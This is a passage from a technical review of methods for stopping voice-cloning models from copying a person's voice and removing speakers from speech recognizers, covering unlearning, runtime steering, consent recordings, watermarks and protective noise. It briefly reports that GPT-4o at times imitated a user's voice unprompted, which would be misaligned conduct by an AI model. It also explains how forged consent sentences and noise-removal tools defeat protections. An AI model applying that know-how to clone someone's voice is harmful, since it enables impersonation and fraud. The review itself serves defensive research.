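Kim and colleagues compared TGU with three other ways of changing the trained model. Their own simpler method, Sample-Guided Unlearning (SGU), needs no teacher. It joins a clip of Moen to a clip of a retained speaker, hides all of the retained speaker's clip, and trains the model to fill it in, so the model learns to follow Moen's voice with someone else's. The drawback is that the gap has sound on only one side, whereas VoiceBox normally has sound on both. Hiding a stretch in the middle would be worse,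 because the model would learn to switch between two people's tempo and rhythm mid-sentence.

The negative gradient method reverses the usual training update on the forget speakers' clips, so each step makes the model worse at reproducing them. Unlike a gradient reversal layer, it needs no speaker classifier.

The last method uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The original model again serves as a teacher. For retained speakers, training makes the new model's output match the teacher's, and for forget speakers, it makes the outputs differ as much as possible:

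L = λ · KL(retained speakers) − (1 − λ) · KL(forget speakers), with λ = 0.5

With both the negative gradient and KL methods, the model can always lower its total loss by doing worse on the forget speakers, such as Moen. Much of the network handles both voice and words, so the damage spreads to the words and to other speakers. TGU and SGU avoid this because they give the model a definite target output, and the loss is lowest when the model produces it.

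Kim and colleagues tested ten speakers that the model was meant to forget. To test retained speakers, they used readers from LibriSpeech, none of whom were in VoiceBox's training data.

| Method | SIM, forget speakers | SIM, retained speakers | WER, forget speakers | WER, retained speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.708 | 0.649 | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Exact retraining | 0.687 | 0.643 | 2.2% | 2.3% |
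| Further training without the ten | 0.675 | 0.658 | 2.3% | 2.2% |
| Negative gradient | 0.402 | 0.437 | 5.0% | 6.1% |
| KL divergence | 0.179 | 0.408 | 47.2% | 5.2% |
| SGU | 0.194 | 0.523 | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| TGU | 0.169 | 0.631 | 2.4% | 2.5% |

The KL method did slightly better than SGU on SIM for the forget speakers alone, but a speech recognizer got nearly half the words in its output wrong. Kim and colleagues describe that output as inaudible noise, which easily meets the method's goal of differing from the teacher. The negative gradient method lowered SIM by similar amounts for forget speakers and for everyone else, so it mostly made the model worse. Kim and colleagues tried four learning rates for each of these methods and reported the best, so a single bad setting is unlikely to explain the results.

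TGU reduced the similarity for retained speakers by only 2.8%. Its SIM of 0.169 on forget speakers is toward the top of the range for different people. About three quarters of real pairs of different people scored below 0.17, so the output may still slightly resemble the sample.

### How far the result extends

With one, three and ten speakers to forget, TGU's speaker similarity (SIM) on those speakers was 0.164, 0.159 and 0.169, and its SIM on retained speakers was 0.624, 0.626 and 0.631. SGU's SIM on retained speakers fell from 0.586 to 0.566 and then 0.523. These runs don't isolate the effect of adding speakers, because the ten-speaker models apparently trained for 145,000 steps and the others for 10,000. The original model trained for 500,000 steps. During unlearning, similarity on forget speakers dropped within the first tenth of the steps. Similarity on retained speakers dropped too,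 and most of the remaining steps went into recovering it.

TGU can also suppress the voice of someone who was never in the training data. Kim and colleagues tested it on one reader from another audiobook collection, LibriTTS, whom the original model copied with a SIM of 0.678. TGU lowered this to 0.186 and SGU to 0.157, and cloning of other speakers worsened by about as much as before. So a developer could suppress Moen's voice even if she had never recorded an audiobook, provided she supplied recordings. Because the test covered only one person, also an audiobook reader, it is little evidence of how well the methods work on voices from phone calls or videos.

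A removal should not affect people who merely sound like the person removed. To check this, Kim and colleagues selected clips of retained speakers whose similarity to a forget speaker's clip exceeded 0.40. The original model copied these with a SIM of 0.637, TGU with 0.622 and SGU with only 0.411. The 0.40 threshold is well above the average for strangers but well below the 0.66 for two clips of one person, so the test does not cover voices as close as a sister's or a professional impersonator's. In those cases the developer has to choose between cloning the relative's voice, which may be close enough to pass for Moen's, and refusing to clone someone who never asked to be removed.

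Twenty-five listeners without audio training rated how similar the copies sounded to the samples, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very similar). For forget speakers, the original model's copies averaged 4.44, SGU's 1.45 and TGU's 1.28. For retained speakers, TGU's averaged 4.67 and SGU's 3.12. Real recordings of the same person scored lower than the original model's copies, at 3.70 for retained speakers and 3.89 for forget speakers, because listeners were told to consider background noise and acoustic conditions as well as the voice, and a voice-cloning model copies all of these from the sample. TGU's ratings for forget speakers are so low that this hardly matters. On a scale from −3 to 3, listeners rated the sound quality of TGU's speech about half a point below the original model's for forget speakers and almost the same for retained speakers.

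Other results are less favorable. Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with a VoiceBox trained on the smaller LibriTTS collection, and removed ten speakers in 10,000 steps. SIM on forget speakers fell from 0.503 to 0.184, but SIM on retained speakers also fell, from 0.610 to 0.548, a loss of 10% compared with 2.8% in the main experiment. The result also depends on guidance, a setting that controls how strongly the output follows the inputs and that anyone running the model can change. SIM on forget speakers was 0.169 with guidance at 0.7, the value in the main experiment, and 0.265 with guidance off, although turning it off also made copies of retained speakers worse. TGU may work less well on other systems. When Lee and colleagues applied it to F5-TTS, SIM fell only from 0.657 to 0.510.

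None of these tests measures memorization. A membership test on the TGU model might still show that Moen's recordings were in the original training data, because TGU starts from weights trained partly on those recordings and trains only on what the model produces when given a sample of her voice.

### Speaker poisoning in StyleTTS2

*Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning* (Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the teacher-guided idea to StyleTTS2, which has a different design, and tests it with up to 100 forget speakers. StyleTTS2 summarizes a sample's voice and manner of speaking in a style vector, which a decoder uses to generate speech. A separate diffusion module learns to produce style vectors for a given sample. The method retrains only this module, with the aim of changing the speaker's identity without affecting the words.

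Their training picks a retained speaker as the target, and half the time it replaces that person's sample with a forget speaker's. The module learns to produce the retained speaker's style vector either way. The loss is the squared distance between the vector it produces and the target vector:

L_poison = ‖z_student − z_target‖²

In the teacher-guided version, a frozen copy of the original module computes the target from the retained speaker's sample. In the encoder-guided version, the target comes directly from StyleTTS2's style encoder, which computes a style vector from a real recording. Lertpetchpun and colleagues expected the encoder's vectors to be cleaner, since a teacher the same size as the student passes on its own errors.

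They also tried adding a triplet loss, which applies only when the sample belongs to a forget speaker:

L_triplet = max(0, ‖z_student − z_target‖² − ‖z_student − z_neg‖² + β)

Here z_neg is the style vector of a forget speaker and β is a margin, set to 0.3. The loss is positive until the output is closer to the target than to the forget speaker by at least β. It is then zero and, unlike the KL objective on VoiceBox, gives no further gradient.

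For comparison, Lertpetchpun and colleagues tested two filters that don't change the weights. One computes the similarity between the sample and every recording of the forget speakers, and swaps the sample for a retained speaker's if any similarity exceeds 0.86. The other is an ideal filter that always correctly identifies whether the sample belongs to a forget speaker.

They report how well each method separates the two groups as an AUC, here the probability that a copy of a retained speaker is closer to its sample than a copy of a forget speaker is. The table covers forget speakers who were in StyleTTS2's training data:

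| Method | AUC, 1 speaker | AUC, 15 speakers | AUC, 100 speakers | WER on forget speakers (1 / 15 / 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 2.7% / 2.8% / 2.8% |
| Similarity filter | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 2.6% / 2.6% / 2.5% |
| Ideal filter | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 2.6% / 2.6% / 2.5% |
| Teacher-guided | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 2.6% / 2.7% / 2.8% |
| Teacher-guided, triplet loss | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 2.9% / 2.8% / 2.8% |
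| Encoder-guided | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 3.0% / 2.9% / 2.9% |
| Encoder-guided, triplet loss | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 7.9% / 3.9% / 5.3% |

The similarity filter failed because it evidently replaced almost everyone's samples, not just the forget speakers'. With the ideal filter, forget speakers' samples had a SIM of about 0.63 to the output, which is how similar a random stranger's voice is under this extractor. With the similarity filter, retained speakers' SIM also dropped to about 0.63, from 0.87. A threshold that suits one comparison raises false alarms when each sample is compared with every recording of every forget speaker. This result is evidence against that threshold, but not much evidence against filters with a better one.

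The AUC of 0.95 for one speaker, the best for any method that changes the weights, also needs careful interpretation. It is higher than the ideal filter's, which should be impossible for a method that only substitutes another voice. The forget speaker's SIM was 0.48, well below the 0.63 of a random stranger. The speech was also worse, with the word error rate (WER) nearly tripling and an automatic estimate of naturalness falling from 4.27 to 3.38 out of 5. Lertpetchpun and colleagues suspect that the triplet loss pushes style vectors outside the range of natural voices, where the decoder can't handle them. Part of the separation therefore comes from broken speech. Among the methods that kept the speech intact, the best AUCs were 0.79, 0.77 and 0.57.

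With 100 speakers to forget, every method came close to failing. The encoder-guided model copied forget speakers with a SIM of 0.81 and retained speakers with 0.83, so it had mostly become slightly worse at copying everyone. Lertpetchpun and colleagues attribute this to many forget speakers' voices being so similar that moving the output away from one moves it toward another. A separate score for resemblance to other people on the forget list barely improved.

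TGU on VoiceBox showed no such decline, but Kim and colleagues tested it on at most ten speakers. Other differences between the two studies could matter as much as the number of speakers. TGU could adjust the whole network, while Lertpetchpun and colleagues changed one module. TGU also substitutes invented voices, whereas their method uses the voices of real retained speakers, who might object to being used in place of Moen. We can't tell which method hides speakers better by comparing SIM values, because unrelated speakers score about 0.09 with one study's extractor and 0.63 with the other's.

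Lertpetchpun and colleagues also tested whether people from the training data are harder to suppress than others. They repeated the experiments with forget speakers whom StyleTTS2 had never trained on, and the best AUC rose from 0.95 to 0.99 with 1 speaker and from 0.77 to 0.81 with 15. All four weight-changing methods separated the groups better for unseen speakers at both sizes, which is stronger evidence of a difference than the two best scores.

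But the one-speaker comparison is weak, because it rests on one person in each condition and some of the gap existed before anyone changed the weights. The unmodified model's AUC was already 0.59 for the unseen speaker and 0.47 for the training speaker. At 15 speakers, the unmodified model's AUC was no higher for unseen speakers, yet the teacher-guided AUC was still 0.10 higher for them. The encoder-guided AUC was only 0.01 higher. In Kim and colleagues' experiments the difference, if any, went the other way. SIM after TGU was 0.186 for the speaker absent from training and 0.164 for the single speaker who was in it.

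If the effect is real, it fits the membership tests on voice cloners, which showed that models copy speakers from their training data slightly more closely than they copy other speakers. A developer who tests a removal method only on voices outside the training data would then overestimate how well it works for someone like Moen, whose audiobooks were in that data.

### Requests that arrive one at a time

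The GDPR usually sets a one-month deadline, so a company can't save up removal requests for long. It could rerun the removal for everyone on the list whenever a new request comes in, but then it would have to keep the recordings of everyone who asked for erasure. Or it could process each request as it comes in, delete the recordings, and apply the next removal to the modified model.

In *Continual Speaker Identity Unlearning with Minimal Interference*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), three of whom also worked on TGU, removed audiobook readers from VoiceBox one after another. Each reader had about 20 minutes of speech, and the team measured every earlier speaker again after each request. The original model copied the first speaker with a SIM of 0.721. TGU reduced this to 0.164, but after it processed a request from a second person, the first speaker's SIM rose back to 0.612.

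The model regains the ability to copy the first speaker because of the loss that protects retained speakers. That loss trains the model to copy whatever voice it gets as a sample, and VoiceBox generalizes from the voices in training to all others. Once the first speaker's recordings are gone, no forget loss counteracts this for her voice, so the ability returns without any new recording of her. The same generalization is why exact retraining doesn't prevent imitation. Routine updates on other people's speech could plausibly also restore a removed voice, though Kim, Kang and colleagues studied only further removals.

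CORTIS is a method for preventing this problem, which its paper calls catastrophic re-learning. It uses TGU's training targets but limits which weights each request can change and in which directions.

To choose the weights, it computes the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a loss is to each weight. A weight's score for request *i* is

score = (F_new + ε) / (max(F_retained, F_1, …, F_(i−1)) + ε)

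F_new is the weight's importance for forgetting the new speaker, F_retained is its importance for copying everyone else, F_1 to F_(i−1) are its importance for the earlier removals, and ε is a small constant. For example, consider two weights that each have an importance of 8 for the new speaker. A weight with an importance of 2 for retained speakers and 4 for an earlier removal scores about 8/4 = 2, while a weight with an importance of 1 for both scores about 8/1 = 8. CORTIS changes only the 30% of weights with the highest scores.

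It also records the main directions in which each removal moved the weights, up to 40 per request, and blocks later requests from moving along them. After every training step, it subtracts from the planned change δ the part that lies along the protected directions, the columns of a matrix U:

δ ← δ − U Uᵀ δ

Suppose a model has only two weights, and removing Moen changed only the first. If a later request called for changing the weights by (3, 4), CORTIS would change them by (0, 4) instead, so the first weight would stay where Moen's removal left it.

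Kim, Kang and colleagues compared CORTIS with SGU, TGU and two additions to TGU that they took from work on image generators. One penalizes large changes to the weights, and the other updates only the weights that matter most for the current request. The table gives SIM:

| Method | Speaker 1, after request 1 | Speaker 1, after request 2 | Speaker 1, after request 3 | Speaker 2, after request 3 | Speaker 3, after request 3 | Retained speakers, after request 3 |
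|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.721 | 0.721 | 0.721 | 0.674 | 0.866 | 0.649 |
| SGU | 0.165 | 0.178 | 0.233 | 0.101 | 0.192 | 0.315 |
| TGU | 0.164 | 0.612 | 0.603 | 0.546 | 0.180 | 0.582 |
| TGU, small changes | 0.229 | 0.344 | 0.638 | 0.555 | 0.106 | 0.580 |
| TGU, selected weights | 0.154 | 0.482 | 0.553 | 0.434 | 0.110 | 0.548 |
| CORTIS | 0.162 | 0.185 | 0.172 | 0.148 | 0.124 | 0.557 |

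Two limits were set from real recordings. A similarity (SIM) of 0.46 is the lowest that still counts as a copy, and 0.32 is the highest that counts as a different person. SGU kept the model from copying any of the three removed speakers, but SIM for retained speakers fell to 0.315, so the model had nearly stopped copying anyone. The two additions slowed the return of the first speaker but did not prevent it. Only CORTIS kept retained speakers above 0.46 and removed speakers below 0.32.

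Blocking directions accounts for part of this. Without it, the first and second speakers' SIM after the third request rose from 0.172 and 0.148 to 0.334 and 0.397. Even then, CORTIS did better than TGU, which may be due to its choice of weights or to its shorter training. After the first request, CORTIS trains for 1,000 steps at a tenth of the learning rate, whereas TGU trains for 10,000 steps. A shorter run gives the loss on retained speakers less time to bring back voices removed earlier. Kim, Kang and colleagues did not run TGU on the short schedule, so it is unknown how much of the gain comes from training less.

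The short schedule also makes CORTIS faster. The third request took 3.5 hours on two high-end GPUs, compared with 29 hours for TGU and 87.5 hours for rerunning TGU on all three speakers together. The first request still needs the full 10,000 steps.

The longest run had five removal requests. All five removed speakers ended with a SIM below 0.18, while SIM for retained speakers fell from 0.649 in the original model to 0.602 after the first request and 0.527 after the fifth. Kim, Kang and colleagues describe the later part of this curve as nearly flat, which is true of requests two to four. But if the average decline since the first request continued, SIM for retained speakers would fall below 0.46 at about the ninth. Five data points are too few to tell whether the decline would continue.

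There are also reasons to expect later requests to be harder. Each request may change 30% of the weights, so five requests can't all use separate ones. Kim, Kang and colleagues show that the selected sets overlap little, with a Jaccard index (the shared weights divided by all the weights in either set) of 0.05 to 0.20. Two random sets of that size would have an index of about 0.18, so some pairs overlap about as much as random sets would. The five voices were also very different from one another, so a request from someone who sounds like an earlier forget speaker would be a harder test.

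CORTIS also keeps some data about the speakers it removes. It deletes their recordings, but to process the next request it needs each earlier speaker's Fisher information and protected directions, which come from training on that speaker's voice. Kim, Kang and colleagues reject a rival method partly because it stores a separately modified model for each speaker, from which anyone could recover the direction that removed that speaker. The directions that CORTIS stores are a compressed record of the same kind. Other researchers have identified speakers from gradients, so a company that kept this data would have to show that it reveals nothing about the people who asked to be forgotten.

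## Blocking imitation of a voice without changing the weights

Changing a model's weights for each removal request takes hours of computing, can bring back voices removed earlier, and makes the model worse at copying everyone else. A provider that runs the model on its own servers can instead intervene while the model generates speech, restrict whose voice samples the model accepts, or check the audio before a user receives it. Speakers can also alter their own recordings before publishing them.

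### Steering the model away from one voice

Lee and colleagues built TruS, which suppresses a voice while the model runs and needs no training. They applied it to F5-TTS, which, like VoiceBox, turns noise into speech over a series of steps. When the voice sample belongs to someone on an opt-out list, TruS changes some of the model's hidden states (activations) during those steps.

Suppose Ingrid Moen is on the list. The provider first runs F5-TTS on one clip from each of *N* other people and averages their activations, separately for every layer and step. The average is the prototype:

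P = (X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N) / N

Lee and colleagues used 30 people. They then take the activation X that a single clip of Moen produces at the same layer and step, subtract the prototype, and scale the result to length 1:

S = (X − P) / ‖X − P‖

S is the direction in which Moen's activation differs from the average person's. The difference is larger at some layers and steps than at others, so TruS measures the cosine similarity of X and P at each one and averages the results for each layer. It selects layers whose average is below a threshold, μ + σ, where μ is the mean of the layer averages and σ is their standard deviation. By this rule at least half the layers always qualify. Within each selected layer, TruS acts only at the steps where the similarity is below that layer's own average. There it subtracts the part of Moen's activation that lies along S:

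X̄ = X − α (X · S) S, with α = 1.2

For example, suppose an activation has only two numbers, and Moen's is (3, 4) while the prototype is (2, 4). S is then (1, 0), and X · S is 3. TruS subtracts 1.2 × 3 = 3.6 from the first number, which gives (−0.6, 4). The second number stays the same because Moen's matches the average. The first drops well below the average person's value of 2 because the formula removes everything along S, including what Moen shares with other people, so TruS does not replace her voice with an average one.

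Lee and colleagues tested the method on ten people from the English part of F5-TTS's training data, and compared it with their own versions of SGU and TGU, the two methods that Kim and colleagues designed for VoiceBox:

| Method | Training time on two GPUs | SIM, opted-out speakers | WER, opted-out speakers | SIM, other speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original F5-TTS | – | 0.657 | 3.36% | 0.678 |
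| SGU | 48 hours | 0.106 | 3.70% | 0.290 |
| TGU | 430 hours | 0.510 | 4.03% | 0.549 |
| TruS | 0 hours | 0.477 | 3.25% | 0.678 |

TruS suppressed the opted-out voices slightly more than TGU, without any training or loss of words. But it lowered SIM only about a third of the way from the original model's score to SGU's. SGU apparently gave almost everyone a random voice, so its score shows how low SIM can go with this extractor.

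A speaker verifier might still accept many of the copies. *Alania-2* (Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial Turkish speech synthesizer whose operator accepts two recordings as the same person if their similarity is at least 0.45. Both teams measure similarity with the same type of network, but they work in different languages and may use different versions of the network. At the 0.45 threshold, the average copy of Moen under TruS would still pass as her.

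SIM for the opted-out speakers also depends on the number of people in the prototype. It was 0.477 with 30 people, 0.535 with 10 and 0.525 with 50. Lee and colleagues chose 30 because it gave the best balance in these same tests, so 0.477 is probably somewhat optimistic for new speakers from the training data.

Results were similar for ten audiobook readers who were not in F5-TTS's training data. Their SIM fell from 0.668 to 0.488, and the word error rate rose from 2.03% to 3.26%. Lee and colleagues present TruS as the first method to cover people outside the training data, although Kim and colleagues had already suppressed one such reader with TGU.

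The test of whether emotion survives TruS used recordings of ten actors and measured how closely the emotion in each copy matched the sample. The score hardly changed, from 0.732 to 0.723. SIM fell from 0.217 to 0.131, but the low starting value means that F5-TTS barely copied these actors even without TruS. The test is therefore weak evidence about whether emotion would survive when TruS suppresses a strong copy.

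### Recognizing who has opted out

TruS works only if the provider recognizes that a sample belongs to Moen. Lee and colleagues assume the provider keeps speaker embeddings of everyone who has opted out, but they did not test how often recognition fails. In the table, the score for other speakers is the original model's, because TruS stays off for them. A recognition error would either leave Moen's voice unprotected or distort the voice of a customer who is entitled to use the service.

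A provider becomes more likely to distort customers' voices as its opt-out list grows. At the 0.45 threshold, Saygili and colleagues wrongly matched 0.45% of pairs of different people. If a provider compared each new sample with 100 opted-out voices at that error rate, and the errors were independent, about 36% of samples from people who had not opted out would match someone on the list. With 1,000 voices, about 99% would. A stricter threshold would prevent most of these errors but miss more samples of Moen. Lertpetchpun and colleagues had the same problem with the filter they tried on StyleTTS2, which also caught most retained speakers.

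With repeated training, a new request can undo an earlier one, as happened when TGU processed requests in sequence. A growing list avoids this because each request only adds an entry.

### Approved voices

A provider can avoid the recognition problem by listing permitted voices instead of forbidden ones. It then needs no information about Moen, and she doesn't have to ask for protection or even know the service exists.

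OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes two measures against voice imitation in GPT-4o's voice mode. During training, OpenAI rewarded answers in preset voices it had created with voice actors. A separate classifier compared the output with the chosen preset voice as the model spoke, and ended the conversation if the voice didn't match. The classifier was necessary because in rare cases the model had started to imitate the user's voice without being asked.

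In internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation from the preset voice. It was right in 96% of the English conversations it flagged and 95% of those in other languages. OpenAI acknowledged that the classifier ended more non-English conversations than necessary. The card doesn't give the number of tests, which could be dozens or thousands. The test set also included many deliberate deviations, so false alarms would probably make up a larger share of the cut-off conversations in ordinary use, where deviations are rare.

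OpenAI still restricts its newer voice model in this way. According to *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the model uses predefined voices in ChatGPT and has safeguards against imitating real people. There is less evidence for those safeguards than in 2024. The *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports that the model, tested without its surrounding safeguards, complied with company policy from the start when testers tried impersonation and voice cloning. The card gives no success rates for either.

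### Consent recordings

Large providers that clone voices from samples usually ask for proof that the speaker agreed. OpenAI requires two recordings. In one, the speaker reads a fixed sentence that begins "I am the owner of this voice", and the request fails if the speaker departs from the script. The other is a sample of up to 60 seconds, which must be in the same voice. Only eligible customers can use the feature, and each organization can have at most 20 such voices.

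Google Cloud's *Chirp 3: Instant Custom Voice* asks for nearly the same sentence, followed by a sample of up to ten seconds, and is restricted to customers who apply for access. Microsoft's *MAI Voice 1 Model Card* likewise requires an application and a recorded statement of consent to use a model that copies a voice from a few seconds of audio. For another of its voice products, Microsoft may compare voiceprints from the consent recording with those from random parts of the training audio, according to *Data, privacy, and security for text to speech*.

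These checks stop someone who has only Moen's audiobooks, since she never reads the consent sentence in them. They are weaker against someone who can generate the sentence in her voice with another company's cloning tool, which is easier when the sentence is fixed and can be prepared in advance. To prevent this for personal voices, Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure AI Speech text to speech* requires business customers to record users inside their own apps and to block recordings made earlier. Microsoft depends on those customers to enforce the rule.

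Saygili and colleagues make what they call a professional clone by training a small add-on to the model on one to five minutes of speech. The speaker must read aloud a sentence drawn at random from about three million possibilities, which expires after 15 minutes. A speech recognizer checks the words, and a verifier compares the voice with the uploaded recordings. The company's service won't synthesize any sentence that is waiting to be read, but it can't stop another company's tool from doing so.

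They tested the verifier on 13 speakers, with 84 pairs of recordings from the same person and 2,460 pairs from different people. They report that at the 0.45 threshold it rejects 0.5% of genuine speakers and accepts 0.45% of impostors. The 0.5% can't be a simple count, because one rejection among 84 pairs would be 1.2%, so it is probably an estimate from a fitted curve. The impostor recordings came from other real people, so the test does not show how often the verifier would accept a cloned voice, which is the more relevant threat here.

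The live reading doesn't apply to the service's instant clones, which need only a short sample. For those, Saygili and colleagues admit, "only the user's statement of consent stands in the way of misuse". They reserve the stricter check for professional clones because these reproduce a voice more closely, with an average similarity of 0.77 to the real speaker. But instant clones of the same speakers averaged 0.65, also well above the level the company's own verifier accepts as a match. They also list the lack of a watermark and of a specific policy on public figures as gaps, and plan to add live verification for instant clones.

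OpenAI also lets all its API customers (developers who build on its models) generate a voice from a written description of its accent, age, pitch and texture, without submitting a voice sample or a consent recording. It forbids asking for an imitation of a named person and warns that voices may not be unique, but its documentation doesn't mention a check on whether a generated voice resembles a real person. A description is much less precise than a sample, so any one attempt would be unlikely to match Moen closely. But a customer can create up to 100 voices per organization and keep the closest.

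People can also withdraw consent. HeyGen (2026), which makes talking-head videos, requires verified consent and lets people request the removal of their voice at any time. Microsoft's code of conduct has a similar rule for its customers. Removal here means that a service deletes or stops using a stored voice, without changing the underlying model.

### Watermarks

Watermarks help trace a copy after someone has made it. Since July 31, 2026, OpenAI has added an inaudible signal called SynthID to supported GPT-Live audio, and HeyGen uses a similar system called AudioSeal. Anyone who suspects a recording is synthetic can upload it to OpenAI's public checking tool.

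OpenAI's tool can confirm that a file came from the company's systems, but finding no signal proves little. According to OpenAI, the tool recognizes only audio that the company's products processed, and only if the signal is still there. Coverage also varies by product and model. If someone cloned Moen's voice with F5-TTS and used it to call her bank, the tool would find nothing. A positive result identifies the company whose software made the audio, but doesn't show whose voice it copies or whether that person agreed.

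### Noise that speakers add to their own recordings

The controls so far all depend on a provider. Speakers can act alone by adding protective noise to their recordings before they publish them. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *De-AntiFake*, describe the idea as adding a disturbance δ to a recording x, with a limit ε on its size:

x′ = x + δ, with δ no larger than ε

x′ should sound almost the same as x to a listener, but a cloning model should process it as someone else's voice. Because a cloning model is a mathematical function, software can calculate how small changes to the waveform would change the features that the model extracts from the voice. The software then repeatedly adjusts the disturbance δ to push those features away from the speaker's real ones.

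Protective noise works best when the software generating it has access to the cloning model. Fan and colleagues tested three kinds of noise on six cloning systems, using five sentences from each of 25 audiobook readers. Without protection, 739 of the 750 clones passed at least one of two speaker verifiers. With a noise called AntiFake, one verifier accepted only 2–6% of the clones from the four systems the noise was designed for, but 43% and 33% from the other two. Speakers rarely know which system an impersonator will use, so the higher figures better indicate what they can expect.

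*RVCBench* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of 18 open voice-cloning models on audiobook recordings protected by four methods. Cloning quality dropped for most models, but by very different amounts. SafeSpeech and its variant SPEC were generally the most effective, and two models, Spark-TTS and MOSS-TTSD, were especially easy to disrupt. Both also did badly on ordinary noisy recordings, so they may have failed because they handle poor audio badly, not because the protection is strong. Background sounds and other people's voices also made cloning worse across the benchmark, though about half the models still got the words right when the sample had background noise.

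Jin and colleagues then ran SPEC-protected recordings through an ordinary noise remover, which recovered only a little of the lost quality. They conclude that simple denoising is generally not enough to defeat the protection.

Tools designed to remove protective noise work much better than ordinary noise removers. Fan and colleagues found that the verifier accepted 4% to 15% of clones made from protected recordings, depending on the type of noise, but 66% to 75% after the recordings were cleaned with such a tool. In a test with 20 listeners, cleaning also made the clones sound more like the real speaker. Designing the noise with full knowledge of the cleaning tool did not help much. The failure of an ordinary noise remover is therefore weak evidence that a recording is secure, and Fan and colleagues warn that protective noise may give people a false sense of safety.

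Moen also has to protect a recording before she publishes it, and an impersonator would need only one unprotected copy of an older audiobook. New cloning models and tools for removing the noise keep appearing, but she can't update the noise in files that people have already downloaded.

### Who has to act, and what happens when the weights are public

The table compares these options with changing the weights:

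| Option | Who has to act | Speakers absent from training | If the weights become public |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruS | The speaker opts out, and the provider recognizes the voice and runs the code | Covered, but only partly suppressed | Users can leave the code out |
| Preset voices with an output check | The provider | Covered without a request | Users can leave the check out |
| Consent recording | The provider, and anyone who wants their own voice cloned | Covered without a request | Users can skip it |
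| Watermark | The provider | Copies can be traced but not prevented | Users can skip it if separate software adds it |
| Protective noise | The speaker or publisher | Covered only for protected recordings | Unaffected, but cleaning undoes much of it |
| Changing the weights, as with TGU | The speaker supplies recordings, and the developer retrains | Kim and colleagues suppressed one such reader | The change stays in the weights, though further training may undo it |

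For a company that keeps its weights private, an approved list of voices protects far more people than an opt-out list and doesn't require embeddings of the people who object. However, it limits customers to the voices the company permits. A company that sells cloning can't be as strict, so it depends on the quality of its consent check. It could add an opt-out list in case someone gets past the check with a forged consent recording.

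Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the controls in the surrounding software. For example, people can already run F5-TTS without TruS. A developer who wants to release the weights of a cloning model that won't copy Moen therefore has to change them first, with the drawbacks and uncertainties that the VoiceBox and StyleTTS2 experiments showed. If the developer has already released an earlier version, people can keep using it.

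## Removing a speaker from speech recognition models

A speech recognizer can't imitate Ingrid Moen, but she may still ask a company to remove her from it, and she could mean two opposite things. If the company trained the recognizer on her audiobooks without permission and she also uses its dictation app, she wants the model to lose whatever it kept from her recordings and still transcribe her as well as it would any stranger. But when she joins a video call whose host has turned on automatic transcription, she wants the recognizer to leave out her words, even if it was never trained on her voice.

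Researchers use the word "unlearning" both for removing the influence of Moen's recordings on a model and for making the model unable to transcribe her speech. The word error rate (WER) on her speech distinguishes the two. After the first kind of removal, it should equal the WER of a model trained without her recordings, which is usually slightly higher than the original model's. After the second, it should be close to 100%. To make the model fail on her speech, the company must keep information that the first kind of removal would require it to delete, as it must to block clones of her voice.

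### Separating memory from general encoding

Han and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR*, work on the first request. They fine-tuned the HuBERT encoder to transcribe VCTK, a collection of English sentences read aloud. They split 108 of its speakers into 95 to retain, 5 to forget and 8 for testing, with a similar mix of genders and accents in each group. They trained the original model on the 95 and the 5 together. They trained a second model, which they call the gold model, on only the 95, and it shows what repeating the fine-tuning without the 5 speakers would produce.

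Ok and colleagues held out a tenth of each training speaker's recordings so they could test the five people on clips that neither model had trained on. For the attack, they used logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to try to tell training speakers from others using the encoder's hidden states at each layer of both models.

In the early layers of both models, the classifier's accuracy on the five forget speakers was above 0.8. The gold model had never trained on these speakers, so its result can't come from memorization. The early layers encode voices in such detail that a classifier can separate almost any two groups of people, a confound that also undermined several earlier membership tests. At layer 6, accuracy fell to 0.52 on the gold model, about chance, but was still 0.75 on the original model. This gap is due to training on the five speakers' recordings. It persisted for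 several more layers and closed in the last ones, where the encoder specializes in the words.

Testing only the original model would have wrongly pointed to the early layers, where its scores were highest. The comparison needs a second model that has never been trained on the speakers in question. Training one is easy when the fine-tuning data is VCTK, but infeasible for anyone outside the company when the original model was trained on millions of hours of speech.

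### Dispersing a speaker's cluster

Ok and colleagues then tried to remove the five speakers without retraining. They attached a small speaker classifier to layer 6 and trained it to identify the 100 training speakers, with the encoder frozen. The classifier turns each clip into an embedding, and each person's clips form a cluster. They then used k-means to find the centre of the cluster for each speaker they wanted to remove.

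In the next stage, they unfroze the encoder and trained it to push the forget speakers' embeddings away from those centres. For an embedding *z* and its centre *c*, the dispersion loss is

L = ln(1 + exp((cos(*z*, *c*) − m) / τ))

The margin m was 0, and τ sets how sharply the loss rises. If τ were 0.1, an embedding with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its centre would have a loss of 8.0. At a similarity of 0 the loss would be 0.69, and at −0.3 only 0.05. The loss therefore has little effect once the embedding points away from the old centre. Two other terms protect the retained speakers. One is the ordinary transcription loss, computed only on their speech, and the other stabilizes their embeddings.

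The table compares the result with six other ways of changing the model. Most of them apply their forgetting objective to the same speaker embeddings. Random labelling trains the model on wrong speaker names. Bad teaching makes the model imitate an incompetent one on the speakers to be forgotten. SCRUB pushes the model's output away from the original model's, and DUCK moves the embeddings of the speakers to be forgotten toward another speaker's cluster. Membership is the classifier's score on new clips, in percent. A higher score means the clips look more like training data.

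| Method | WER, forget | WER, retained | WER, unseen speakers | Membership, forget | Membership, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.90% | 7.75% | 7.69% | 60.1 | 70.4 |
| Gold model | 11.05% | 7.43% | 7.06% | 52.7 | 69.8 |
| Further training without the five | 8.58% | 6.64% | 6.36% | 60.5 | 70.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 99.61% | 6.91% | 6.57% | 64.4 | 78.0 |
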